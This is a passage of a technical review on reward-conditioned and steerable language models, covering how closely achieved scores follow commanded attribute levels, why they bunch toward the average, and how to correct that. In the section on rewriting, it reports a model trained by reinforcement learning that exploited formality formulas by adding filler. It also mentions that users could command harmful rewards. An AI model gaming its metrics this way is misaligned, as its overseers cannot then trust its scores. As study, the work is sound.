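Dong and colleagues evidently expected the model to miss some of its commands, because their last training step corrects for misses. They command quality 9, sample several answers to each training prompt, and score the answers with the attribute prediction model. Then they train the model again, using the predicted attributes as labels instead of the commanded ones, much as Abadal Lloret and colleagues later did. This changes the quality label only when an answer's predicted quality isn't 9. Without relabelling, an answer that scored 7 would keep its label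 of 9, and the model would learn to associate 9 with lower quality.

The step also adds examples of good answers, and Dong and colleagues attribute its benefit to them. The benefit was small. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's total score on 80 questions rose from 103.7% to 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's, while scores for identical answers varied by 0.2 points when GPT-4 judged them repeatedly.

### HelpSteer

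Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, dropped that step from the recipe after early trials because it "provided minimal gains". They wanted a better assistant, so their decision is little evidence about whether the step improves tracking of the commanded reward. A step could leave benchmark scores unchanged and still bring the scores achieved at middle command levels closer to those commanded.

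One study trained Llama 2 70B with new human ratings, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and tested steering on the last two. Raising the verbosity command nearly tripled the average answer length, from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity command across its whole scale increased the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, by a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

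The paper reports no such sweep for helpfulness or correctness, but another of its experiments provides indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues retrained the model five times, leaving out a different attribute's labels each time, and tested each version on five benchmarks, one for each attribute. They conclude that the model can use each attribute effectively. If so, removing an attribute's labels should worsen the result on that attribute's benchmark more than removing any other attribute's labels does.

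| Attribute and its measure | Change when its own labels go | Largest such change when other labels go |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity, characters | −171 | −107 (helpfulness) |
| Complexity, school grade | −0.64 | −0.39 (coherence) |
| Coherence, perplexity (lower is better) | +0.10 | +0.84 (verbosity) |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | −0.014 | −0.040 (verbosity) |
| Helpfulness, MT-Bench | −0.37 | −0.62 (correctness) |

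Verbosity and complexity pass, but the other three don't. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell further without the verbosity labels than without the correctness labels. Part of the reason is that the ratings overlap. Correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.85 in the training data, so either can substitute for the other, whereas complexity and verbosity correlate with helpfulness at only about 0.25. The overlap would also interfere with a proper sweep, because a tester who holds helpfulness at 4 and lowers correctness to 0 is asking for a kind of answer that the model has hardly ever seen.

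All of these runs used commands for the highest score on each of the five attributes, so they can't show whether a command for correctness 2 produces a half-right answer. But they suggest that the correctness label has little specific effect on correctness.

### Training against the miss

The usual loss contains no penalty for missing the command. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, added one. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on prompts with labels such as "Helpfulness: 5". In a second stage they trained it on pairs of answers, and chose the better answer of each pair by adding up a term for each attribute $i$:

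$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the user commands a level } c_i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's score on the attribute and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. An answer that scores 3 ranks above one that scores 5 when the command is 3, but below it when there is no command.

Guo and colleagues tested control by having GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness test used 200 prompts designed to trick the model into misbehaving. They report that fine-tuning on the labels alone gives some control, and that the second stage preserves it while improving the best scores. Ordinary preference training, which always favours the better answer, improved harmlessness but lacked control, so refining a reward-conditioned model with a standard method afterwards may weaken its control.

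A command for one quality also strongly affects the score for another. With harmlessness set to 5, the model averaged 7.30 for harmlessness and 4.09 for helpfulness. With helpfulness set to 5, it averaged 3.37 for harmlessness and 7.11 for helpfulness. GPT-4, which scored these answers, also produced some of the helpfulness and honesty labels in the training data, so it isn't an independent judge. People who rated the answers under the top commands gave slightly lower scores, averaging 7.56 overall against GPT-4's 7.69.

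A year later, *MOSLIM* (2025) tested a model trained by reinforcement learning to follow requested levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It varied the level of each attribute in turn and found a clear upward trend in all three. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) gets a similar result without putting a command in the text. It scales a "preference vector" for each attribute through five settings from −1 to 1, and the scores that preference models give to answers from Llama-3.1-8B move smoothly in the intended direction. So a higher setting can make answers more helpful, at least when another model judges them.

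Plain instructions may work better than numerical commands. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of a 2.8-billion-parameter model to take a plain instruction to express a concept, and another to take a SteerLM-style list of features with levels. Across 100 concepts with ten instructions each, a judge found the concept more strongly present in answers from the plain-instruction version. The comparison measured how strongly each concept came through at its best setting, so it doesn't show whether level 3 produces less of a concept than level 4.

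### A scale built from comparisons

Anger and formality have no natural unit, so Zhou and colleagues measured them with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. To rate anger, GPT-4 picks the angrier of two texts, and an algorithm turns many of these choices into a rating for each text. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in a different unit, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. A gap of 100 Elo points means that the judge picks the higher-rated text 64% of the time. To reduce the number of comparisons, Zhou and colleagues first rated a library of 300 texts thoroughly, then compared each new text with library texts of similar rating. In a simulation, this needed as little as a third of the comparisons that other strategies did. Human choices closely matched the probabilities predicted from the ratings when GPT-4 was the judge, but not when GPT-3.5 was.

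The sentences in the ten anger bins range from "Let's work on this issue together", rated 860, to "I won't tolerate this madness!", rated 2134. Neighbouring bins are about 140 points apart, so the judge would pick the angrier of two sentences from neighbouring bins only about 69% of the time. Ten levels is close to the most that a judge of this kind can distinguish.

The test needs three quantities. The range is the span of ratings that the levels should cover, and Zhou and colleagues fix it for each attribute beforehand by inspecting the library. Calibration compares the average rating $r_c$ at each level $c$ from 0 to 9 with a target on a straight line between the ends of the range:

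$$r_c^* = R_{\min} + \frac{c}{9}\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=0}^{9} |r_c - r_c^*|$$

Consistency is the standard deviation of the ratings at each level, averaged over the levels. Only conciseness is measured without comparisons, because a word count is enough.

The paper tests two methods that need no training. The first puts a phrase such as "slightly relaxed" or "extremely enraged" in the prompt. The second, representation editing, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the attribute and pushes the activity along it. The table gives some of the calibration errors. Their size suggests that they are measured in levels. If so, a model that always wrote at the midpoint would have an error of 2.5.

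| Attribute | GPT-4, chosen phrases | GPT-4, fixed adverbs | Llama-2 13B, chosen phrases | Llama-2 13B, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.76 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.90 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.01 | 1.63 | 0.58 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 7.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on the same model in 15 cases, and prompting had the lower error in 12 of them. They also suggest that larger models may do worse, but with prompting, the error rises for three attributes and falls for two from the 7B to the 70B version of Llama-2.

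The good results depend on a search. For each model and attribute, Zhou and colleagues tried 20 candidate settings on separate questions and kept the sequence that worked best. With fixed adverbs, from "extremely not" to "extremely", the errors at least roughly double, and for conciseness GPT-4 does much worse than a model stuck at the midpoint would. Phrases chosen for one model didn't transfer well to others either. The best phrases for two models could even come in a different order, so going up one model's list can lower the intensity of another model's answers. The effect of a number in a reward-conditioned model's input also has to be checked.

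### Which attributes follow the command

Zhou and colleagues measured distance from a target. Labroo and colleagues, whose rank correlations for each prompt came up earlier, measured only whether the outputs followed the commanded order, and their study is the best recent evidence on that question. They asked three open models, Llama 3.2-11B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B, to write arguments, stories and descriptions of data at five levels of each of six qualities. GPT-4.1 compared the five versions in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. With three models and three tasks, each quality has nine correlations. The table gives their range and plain average, then the average when the prompt also fixes the level of a second quality.

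| Quality | Lowest and highest | Average | Average with a second command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Politeness | 0.73 to 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Humour | 0.73 to 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Assertiveness | 0.66 to 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Clarity | −0.02 to 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation by 0.1, so 0.94 means roughly one such swap in every two prompts. At the low end, Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02, with a spread of 0.52 across prompts. Randomly ordering five texts would give an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5, so the clarity command had no visible effect on Llama's arguments.

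Clarity may be difficult because chat models have learned to write clearly whatever the request, and the low levels require them to write unclearly. It may also be hard to judge, since a short vague argument can look clearer than a long precise one. The results can't separate these explanations. Clarity did reach 0.92 in Gemma's stories, so the command can work in some cases.

These correlations don't account for the distance between levels. Also, a judge who sees five versions side by side can notice differences that a reader of only one version would miss. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), a study of sliders for qualities such as playfulness, regresses the judge's score on the slider's seven levels, and the slope also measures the size of the effect.

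The last column of the table shows that adding a second command lowers the average for every quality, even though the pairs were meant to be independent. This matters for any model that takes several scores at once. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem. Within a model family, newer or larger versions often came closer to the requested change in a text, but all of them still changed attributes they hadn't been asked to change. Spelling out a scale from 1 to 10 in the prompt helped only slightly.

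### Correctness

Education researchers have been testing commands for correctness, though they don't call them that. They want language models to take exams in place of students to estimate how hard the questions are, so a model must get the same share of answers wrong as the students would. The scorer is an answer key, which is a nearly ideal second judge.

In most tests, telling a model to simulate a more able student did not reliably raise its score. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that most strong models stay near perfect accuracy whatever ability the prompt describes. In one test, OpenAI's o1 (2024) scored 99.0% across the student personas. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Benedetto and colleagues that measured monotonicity, meaning whether accuracy rises with the ability stated in the prompt. On a set of science questions,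 GPT-3.5 scored 0.86 for monotonicity and the more capable GPT-4 scored only 0.74. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a later test of more than 20 models, which also found no consistent differences between "low", "average" and "high" students.

Some models do better. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) told models which mathematical skills a student had and hadn't mastered, and scored their multiple-choice answers. Claude followed the instructions best and GPT-4o came second. DeepSeek followed them less closely, although it was strong at mathematics. Naming the missing skills may have helped, because it is a more concrete command than "act like a weak student".

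None of these models was trained on scored answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) attributes the result to a failure to suppress knowledge, but acknowledges that it tried only prompts without examples and did no fine-tuning on students' answers. *PS²* (2026) considers prompts too inconsistent for controlling proficiency. It instead trains a weak model on typical student errors, sets proficiency between that model's level and a strong model's, and calibrates the setting where target test scores are available.

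### Lowering and raising

Lowering a score should be easier than raising it. A model that can answer 60% of a set of questions can reach any lower accuracy by giving wrong answers on purpose, but a command for 90% won't give it the knowledge it lacks. Its tracking curve could follow the ideal line up to 0.6 and would then have to go flat. The same applies to quality in general, since a model can spoil a good answer in many ways but has few ways to improve on the best one it can write.

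The exam results come from chat models that were trained towards correct answers, and nothing in that training connected a low level with a wrong answer, so they are not a clear counterexample. A reward-conditioned model has been trained to predict bad answers when given low scores, so it should follow a command for a low score more readily. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this by commanding harmful rewards. The steering tests in SteerLM and HelpSteer don't settle whether reward-conditioned models follow low commands in this way, because neither tested a range of commanded values for quality or correctness.

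Lowering a score to a specific target is harder than just lowering it. To score 30% when it could score 60%, the model has to deliberately give wrong answers to half of the questions it would have got right, which requires some idea of which ones those are. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* found that models lack this kind of insight into their own limits.

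## Why do achieved scores bunch towards the average?

A model that had learned its training data perfectly would achieve the commanded score on every prompt where that score is possible, as long as the same reward model labelled the data and scores the answers. Reward conditioning therefore doesn't inherently cause compression, which is a slope below 1 between commanded and achieved scores. If answers scored by that reward model still fall short of high commands and exceed low ones, then either the model learned imperfectly or some prompts have no answer with the commanded score.

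### Why a perfect model would not compress

In the ideal case described earlier, the model's new answers come from the same population as the training answers with the commanded label. Regression to the mean, in which the best students on one exam tend to do less well on the next, doesn't apply here. It requires a second measurement with new errors, but the reward model always gives the same text the same score. A second judge would introduce such errors. A later section covers the flattening that noisy labels cause.

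*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for control agents. If the agent has learned its conditional distribution exactly, and the data include runs with the commanded reward, any shortfall comes from randomness in the environment. Text generation has no such randomness, because choosing a word always adds exactly that word.

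Limited data causes learning errors, but these needn't pull scores towards the average. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows, under fairly strong assumptions, that the gap between target and result is mostly a random term that is as likely to be positive as negative and shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs. The bunching therefore needs a more specific cause.

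One possible explanation is that the model learns to use the score only weakly, because even full use of it would barely lower the training loss. If scores follow a standard normal distribution and developers round them to one decimal place, each score contains about 5.4 bits of information. A 200-token answer at 1.5 bits per token contains 300 bits. Perfect use of the score would therefore lower the loss by less than 2%, and by even less if the score is partly predictable from the prompt.

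### Two ways to get a slope of 0.4

Suppose a model follows its command $c$ with probability $w$, and otherwise answers as if it had seen no score. Its usual answers have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The average achieved reward is

$$m(c) = wc + (1-w)\mu$$

so the slope is simply $w$. With $w = 0.4$, $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, a command of 2 gives an average of 0.8, although the model never aims for 0.8. The answers are a mixture of 2s and ordinary answers, and their variance has two parts:

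$$s(c)^2 = (1-w)\tau^2 + w(1-w)(c-\mu)^2$$

This variance is 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56 at a command of 2 and 0.6 at a command of 0, which gives standard deviations of about 1.25 and 0.77.

A model can reach the same slope while following every command imprecisely. It might not fully separate the label 2.0 from 1.5 or 2.5, and so learn how to write a 2 from answers with all of those labels. On a standard normal curve, 1.5s outnumber 2.5s by about seven to one, so the blend leans towards the average. If the influence of a training answer falls off with the distance between its label and the command, along a normal curve of width $b$, the achieved rewards have

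$$m(c) = \frac{c}{1+b^2}, \qquad s(c)^2 = \frac{b^2}{1+b^2}$$

A width of 1.22 gives a slope of 0.4, so the average at a command of 2 is again 0.8. But the standard deviation is 0.77 at every command.

The two models have identical tracking curves but different histograms. The table gives the share of answers in each band at a command of 2.

| Achieved reward | Follows 40% of the time | Shrinks every command |
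|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 19% | 5% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 23% | 30% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 15% | 47% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 44% | 17% |
| Above 2.5 | under 1% | 1% |

The scores of real answers that follow a command would spread around 2, so the peak would be lower and wider. The tester should also draw a separate histogram for each prompt, because a model that always follows the command on some prompts and never on others produces two humps in the pooled data but only one for each prompt.

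A model may learn to ignore a command if the training signal behind it is unreliable. *Improving Citation Text Generation* (2024) suggests this explanation for a system that wrote citations to a requested length. During training, the lengths came from another model, which predicted them badly. The system did worse than one without length control, perhaps because it had learned to ignore the requested length.

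### Scarce examples and coarse labels

Extreme commands have few training examples. In a set of 100,000 answers with normally distributed scores, about 4,000 would have the label 0.0, 540 the label 2.0 and 44 the label 3.0. A model is likely to follow the rarer labels less often, or to treat them more like nearby labels that are more common. Either would flatten the tracking curve at its ends while leaving the middle steep.

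Yang and colleagues, whose dialogue rewards clustered in this way, generated more examples with high rewards. Their partly trained model wrote 20,000 new answers under commands that set every reward but one to its maximum. They kept only answers that exceeded a cut-off, such as the 70th percentile, on at least one reward, and trained on these and on original answers filtered by the same rule. The extra training improved the best combinations of rewards, but they didn't report whether it made the tracking curve steeper. Because the filter removes answers that score poorly on every reward, it could well weaken control when low rewards are commanded.

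Rounding has a smaller effect. When scores are rounded to one decimal place, the label 2.0 covers scores from 1.95 to 2.05, which average 1.998 on a standard normal curve. When they are rounded to whole numbers, the label 2 covers scores from 1.5 to 2.5, and the average drops to 1.85 because the lower scores in that range are more common. A perfect model trained on those whole-number labels would have a slope of about 0.92.

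Quantile tokens limit the range more severely. The top fifth of a standard normal distribution averages 1.40 and the bottom fifth −1.40, so a perfect model with five such tokens can't average 2 under any command. This counts as compression only if the tester assigns the top token a target of 2. The tester can avoid this by comparing the average score achieved under each token with the average of that token's band.

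### Scores that a prompt cannot reach

Training scores come from many prompts, and few prompts allow the whole range of scores. The correct answer to a request for the capital of France can hardly be improved, while an open-ended request for a story leaves room for excellent work. If the model is commanded to score 2 on a prompt where no answer scores 2, the ideal conditional distribution doesn't exist, and whatever the model writes will get a different score.

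Suppose half the prompts allow scores from −2 to 1 and the other half from −1 to 2, and a model always returns the available score nearest to the one commanded.

| Command | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that allow −2 to 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompts that allow −1 to 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The slope of the averages is 0.8, and no further training could improve it. To find out how much of a real model's compression comes from this cause, a tester can sample many answers to each prompt under different commands and record the highest and lowest scores. If one of a hundred answers reaches 2, that score was achievable and the other answers missed it. If none does, the score may still have been achievable, since a better writer might have reached it.

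A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, which also shifts the range of scores a prompt allows. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead trained their reward model in *HelpSteer2* to predict human ratings from 0 to 4, which they argue makes scores comparable between prompts.

A model can meet some commands that exceed what the prompt supports, but the content gets worse. In *Improving Citation Text Generation*, the model wrote the same citation at 20, 30 and 50 tokens. When it had to write more than the original citation contained, it began to invent comments, especially criticisms. One 50-token version included a criticism that contradicted the cited paper's abstract. A tracking curve for length would still show that answer as a success.

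### Too little change, and the wrong change

Chang and colleagues measure two kinds of error in text rewriting, miscalibration and side effects. They treat each text as a point with four coordinates: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas, rather than a reward model, score each coordinate from 0 to 1. A request is an arrow from the original text to the goal. Miscalibration is how far the rewrite undershoots or overshoots the goal along the arrow, as a share of the arrow's length. Side effects are the movement at right angles to the arrow, as a share of the total movement.

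If a user asks for 0.4 more formality, and the model adds 0.2 but also raises reading difficulty by 0.2, the miscalibration is 0.5 and the side effects are 0.71. Miscalibration also includes overshooting, so it doesn't measure only compression. Returning the text unchanged gives a miscalibration of 1.

Larger models do better mainly on calibration. The median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects improved much less, and even Llama 3.3 70B, the best model in the Llama family, had a median of 0.718. The requests used words such as "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers, so part of the miscalibration may come from a different reading of those words.

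Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for its distance from the goal. The test covered only reading difficulty and formality, and most requests asked for a change in just one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts the model had not seen in training.

| Version | Distance from goal | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
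| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full distance | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |

Before training, the model's average miscalibration was about the same as if it had changed nothing. In 13% of cases it ignored the command and returned the text unchanged, which also kept its side effects low. After training, the model stopped copying and miscalibration fell by 70%, while side effects rose slightly. The goals were reachable, so most of the original miscalibration therefore came from what the model had learned to do.

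The training also taught the model to exploit the formulas. In one rewrite, it made a news story less formal by adding filler such as "totally getting roasted". The formality score fell by 17 points, but the sentences grew longer and the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6.

### SteerLM 2.0

Wang and colleagues set out to correct the original SteerLM's lack of any penalty for missed commands. Their revised method, SteerLM 2.0, first defines the distribution the model should follow. For a prompt $x$ and requested attributes $a$, Bayes' rule gives

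$$P(y \mid a, x) \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The factor $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes answer $y$, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the answer has the requested attributes. The reward model returns one score for each attribute rather than a probability, so Wang and colleagues convert each score into a distribution over likely levels. They rescale the score to $r$ between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution, which is confined to that interval, with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. The value 24 matches the distribution of their training data.

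Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model $Q_\theta$ is from the target distribution:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a,x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid a,x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(y \mid a,x)\big)$$

If the training answers came from the target distribution, this would reduce to ordinary fine-tuning. They generally don't, so the original SteerLM model $Q'$ writes ten answers to each prompt, and each answer gets two weights:

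$$w_i \propto \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}, \qquad b_i \propto \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

The weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ each add up to 1 over the ten answers. $w_i$ reflects how likely an answer should be, and $b_i$ reflects how likely the current model makes it. Training raises the probability of answers for which $w_i$ exceeds $b_i$ and lowers the others. At the start $Q_\theta$ equals $Q'$, so every $b_i$ is 0.1. Training then pushes an answer with a $w_i$ of 0.3 up with strength 0.2, and one with a $w_i$ of 0.02 down with strength 0.08.

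The subtraction resembles one in *BRAIn* (2024), a method that aims only for high-reward answers. Without the subtraction, every sampled answer would get a positive weight, so training would raise the probability of bad answers along with good ones.

Even a model that matched this target perfectly would bunch its scores towards the average somewhat, because the Beta distribution blurs the levels. Its standard deviation is about 0.4 points in the middle of the 0-to-4 scale. By the same reasoning as for blurred labels, if ordinary answers to a prompt varied by 0.5 points, the target distribution would have a slope of roughly 0.6 or less. A narrower curve would give a steeper slope but leave fewer of the ten answers with significant weight.

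Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM 2.0 on a single combination of attribute values, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2, because they wanted good answers. They don't report how closely the responses matched the requested values. After two rounds, the score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-part chat questions, rose from 8.17 to 8.28. Scores on three other benchmarks changed little and mostly fell. The method's objective is well suited to steepening the tracking curve, but with only one command in training, the experiment can't show whether it does.

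### The same problem in control agents

Some of the best measurements of missed targets come from control agents, whose errors don't all point towards the average. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* gives the target reward its own path through the network, so that the other inputs can't crowd it out. On a scale where the seven targets run from 0 to 100, this cut the average error for a simulated four-legged robot from 23.2 to 3.5 when the training data contained runs of varied quality. Over all tasks, the error fell by 45% for simulated robots and 66% for Atari games. On one narrower dataset, the error only fell from 36.9 to 36.3, while an agent that always scored 50 would have had an error of 28.6. Wachi and colleagues studied an agent that takes a target for reward and another for safety cost, a running total of unsafe behaviour. With the target cost set to 20 in nine robot tasks, the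 actual cost ranged from 0.01 to 2.23 times the target. The agent was far too cautious in some tasks and exceeded the limit in others, so a correction measured on one task could increase the error on another.

### Commanding more than is wanted

The easiest remedy is to leave the model unchanged and use its tracking curve to find the command that produces the desired average score. Yang and colleagues assumed the curve was a straight line instead of measuring it.

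Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely scores matched their targets in *Persona Dosing*, which controls traits such as sycophancy and humour by altering the model's internal activity. For each trait, they tried a range of strengths on ten questions and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 0 to 100. They then fitted a curve of score against strength that could flatten but never fall, and chose the lowest strength at which the curve reached the target. On ten new questions, the average score missed the target by 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

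Those errors cover only targets within the range of the fitted curve. Of 28 combinations of trait and target, 22 were reachable for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. The curves also differed between traits. In a retrained version for Qwen, reaching a target of 60 took twice as much strength for "evil" as for hallucination. Jin and colleagues remeasure the curve whenever they update the part of the system that applies the trait.

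The shape of the fitted curve matters as well. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, corrected the number of words they requested from Llama 3 8B with a cubic formula:

$$W' = 23.79 + 0.000043\,W + 0.01226\,W^2 - 0.000033\,W^3$$

Here $W$ is the length wanted and $W'$ the length to request. The formula gives a request of 50 words when 50 are wanted, 113 for 100, and 250 for 200, which suggests that the model undershot long targets. The paper also mentions an earlier benchmark whose makers wanted 50-word summaries, kept getting longer ones, and requested 25 words instead. So a correction that works for one setup can make the error worse in another. The formula also breaks down beyond 200 words, the longest length tested. $W'$ peaks when $W$ is about 248, and for a 300-word summary it is only 236.

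Searching for a better command needs some caution when a missed target could do harm. Wachi and colleagues began with a target they knew was safe and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a curve and its uncertainty. They tried a new target only if the upper end of its estimated cost stayed below the limit. The corrected targets kept the average cost within the limit in all nine tasks, and the agent did not need retraining.

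All of these corrections target the average score, and getting the average right can make single answers worse. Suppose a user of either invented model with a slope of 0.4 wants a score of 0.8 and accepts anything within half a point. On the tracking curve, an average score of 0.8 corresponds to a command of 2.

| Model | Hits when commanding 0.8 | Hits when commanding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks every command | 41% | 48% |
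| Follows 40% of the time | 57% | 17% |

The correction helps the model that shrinks every command. It harms the other model, because the answers that follow the command now score 2 and the rest score what they would have scored anyway. The average is 0.8 in both cases, so the user would have to look at single answers to notice. With a model that follows the command only some of the time, it is better to command the score wanted, sample several answers and keep the one that scores closest. If each answer has a 40% chance of following the command, at least one of four independent answers will follow it 87% of the time.

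## How much do answers to the same command vary?

The spread in scores among answers to the same command is often larger than the gap between their average score and the target. Papers on reward-conditioned language models usually report only averages, so the clearest figures come from related methods. When Zhou and colleagues used their best phrases to control GPT-4, the standard deviation of the ratings was larger than the error of the average for all five attributes. For happiness, the standard deviation was 1.33 and the error was 0.45. For conciseness, they were 3.41 and 0.79.

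In *Output-Space Search*, Materzok (2026) trained a small model to write stories at a requested position on a numerical scale with formulaic prose at one end. Across about 7,000 stories, the requested position correlated at 0.57 with a separate measure of stock phrases, so the request accounted for about a third of the variation in that measure. Part of the remaining variation arises because the scale and the measure aren't the same thing.

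### When the average is enough

A model commanded to get a reward of 1 might get 0 on half its answers and 2 on the other half, like the agent in the earlier example of an aspiration. Its average reward would be exactly 1, even though every answer missed the command by a full point.

Variation does no harm if many answers are used together. A simulated student who has half mastered a skill should get about half the questions right, and each answer is either right or wrong, so the answers have to vary. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* gave Claude a profile of four grade-4 skills and marked two as forgotten. Claude's accuracy was 85% and 79% on the retained skills and fell sharply on the other two. Such a pattern is visible only in the share of answers that are correct.

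A good average doesn't help someone who reads only one answer, and it doesn't keep every answer within a safety limit. If answers become harmful above a score of 1.5, the model that alternates between 0 and 2 exceeds the limit half the time. Tests that measure only the average would not detect this. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) adjusts the strength of an edit to a model's internals until the average score over a batch reaches a target, and it defines tracking error as the distance between that average and the target. The alternating model would have an error of zero for a target of 1.

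### Variation between prompts and between samples

The law of total variance splits the scatter at a command $c$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A \mid c) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x, c]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid x, c)\big]}_{\text{between samples}}$$

The first part measures how much average scores differ between prompts, and the second measures how much scores vary between answers to the same prompt. Estimating both requires at least two answers per prompt. The table shows invented scores at a command of 1, consistent with the model in the earlier worked example.

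| Prompt | Scores of four answers | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee stain | 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.267 |
| Short poem | −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Tax | −0.9, −0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.347 |

The variances in the last column average 0.293, which estimates the variation between samples. The three prompt averages have a variance of 0.43, but some of that is chance, because each average comes from only four answers. Subtracting 0.293/4 leaves 0.357 for the variation between prompts. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers each, the estimates are

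$$\hat V_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2, \qquad \hat V_{\text{prompt}} = s_{\text{averages}}^2 - \frac{\hat V_{\text{answer}}}{K}$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to prompt $i$. A real test needs far more than three prompts. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual practice is to report zero.

With a pass-or-fail scorer, a prompt on which the model succeeds with probability $q$ has a sampling variance of $q(1-q)$. *Instruction-Conditioned Motion Control for Robotic Arms* (2026) gives an example in which results vary widely, both between instructions and between programs written for the same instruction. A model wrote five robot programs for each of 640 instructions. All five failed for 269 instructions, all five succeeded for 69, and the results were mixed for 302. Running only one program per instruction wouldn't show whether a failure came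 from an instruction the model can't carry out or from one it sometimes carries out.

The same law applies to other sources of variation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses it to study agents trained on reward functions that a language model wrote, separating differences between reward functions from differences between training runs. It estimates the two parts with a crossed design, which pairs each of five settings of one factor with each of five settings of the other. A tester could cross prompts with different wordings of the command in the same way.

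The two parts of the variation have different remedies. Sampling more answers and choosing among them addresses the variation between samples. If the tax question scores low under every command, the remedy is a higher command for that question or a reward model whose scores mean the same thing for every prompt.

### Temperature, bin width and length

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the variation between samples nearly disappears. But the variation between prompts remains and can grow, as in Miller's true/false example.

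Wide labels create scatter even in a perfect model, because answers anywhere in the labelled band satisfy the command equally well. If training scores follow a standard normal distribution, a perfect model would have these standard deviations:

| Command | Scatter of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| One decimal place, 0.0 | 0.03 |
| Middle fifth | 0.15 |
| Whole number, 0 | 0.28 |
| Top fifth | 0.47 |
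| "Good" token, threshold at the average | 0.60 |

Rewards in the top fifth vary three times as widely as those in the middle fifth because the top fifth has no upper limit. Training longer on the same labels can't reduce any of these figures.

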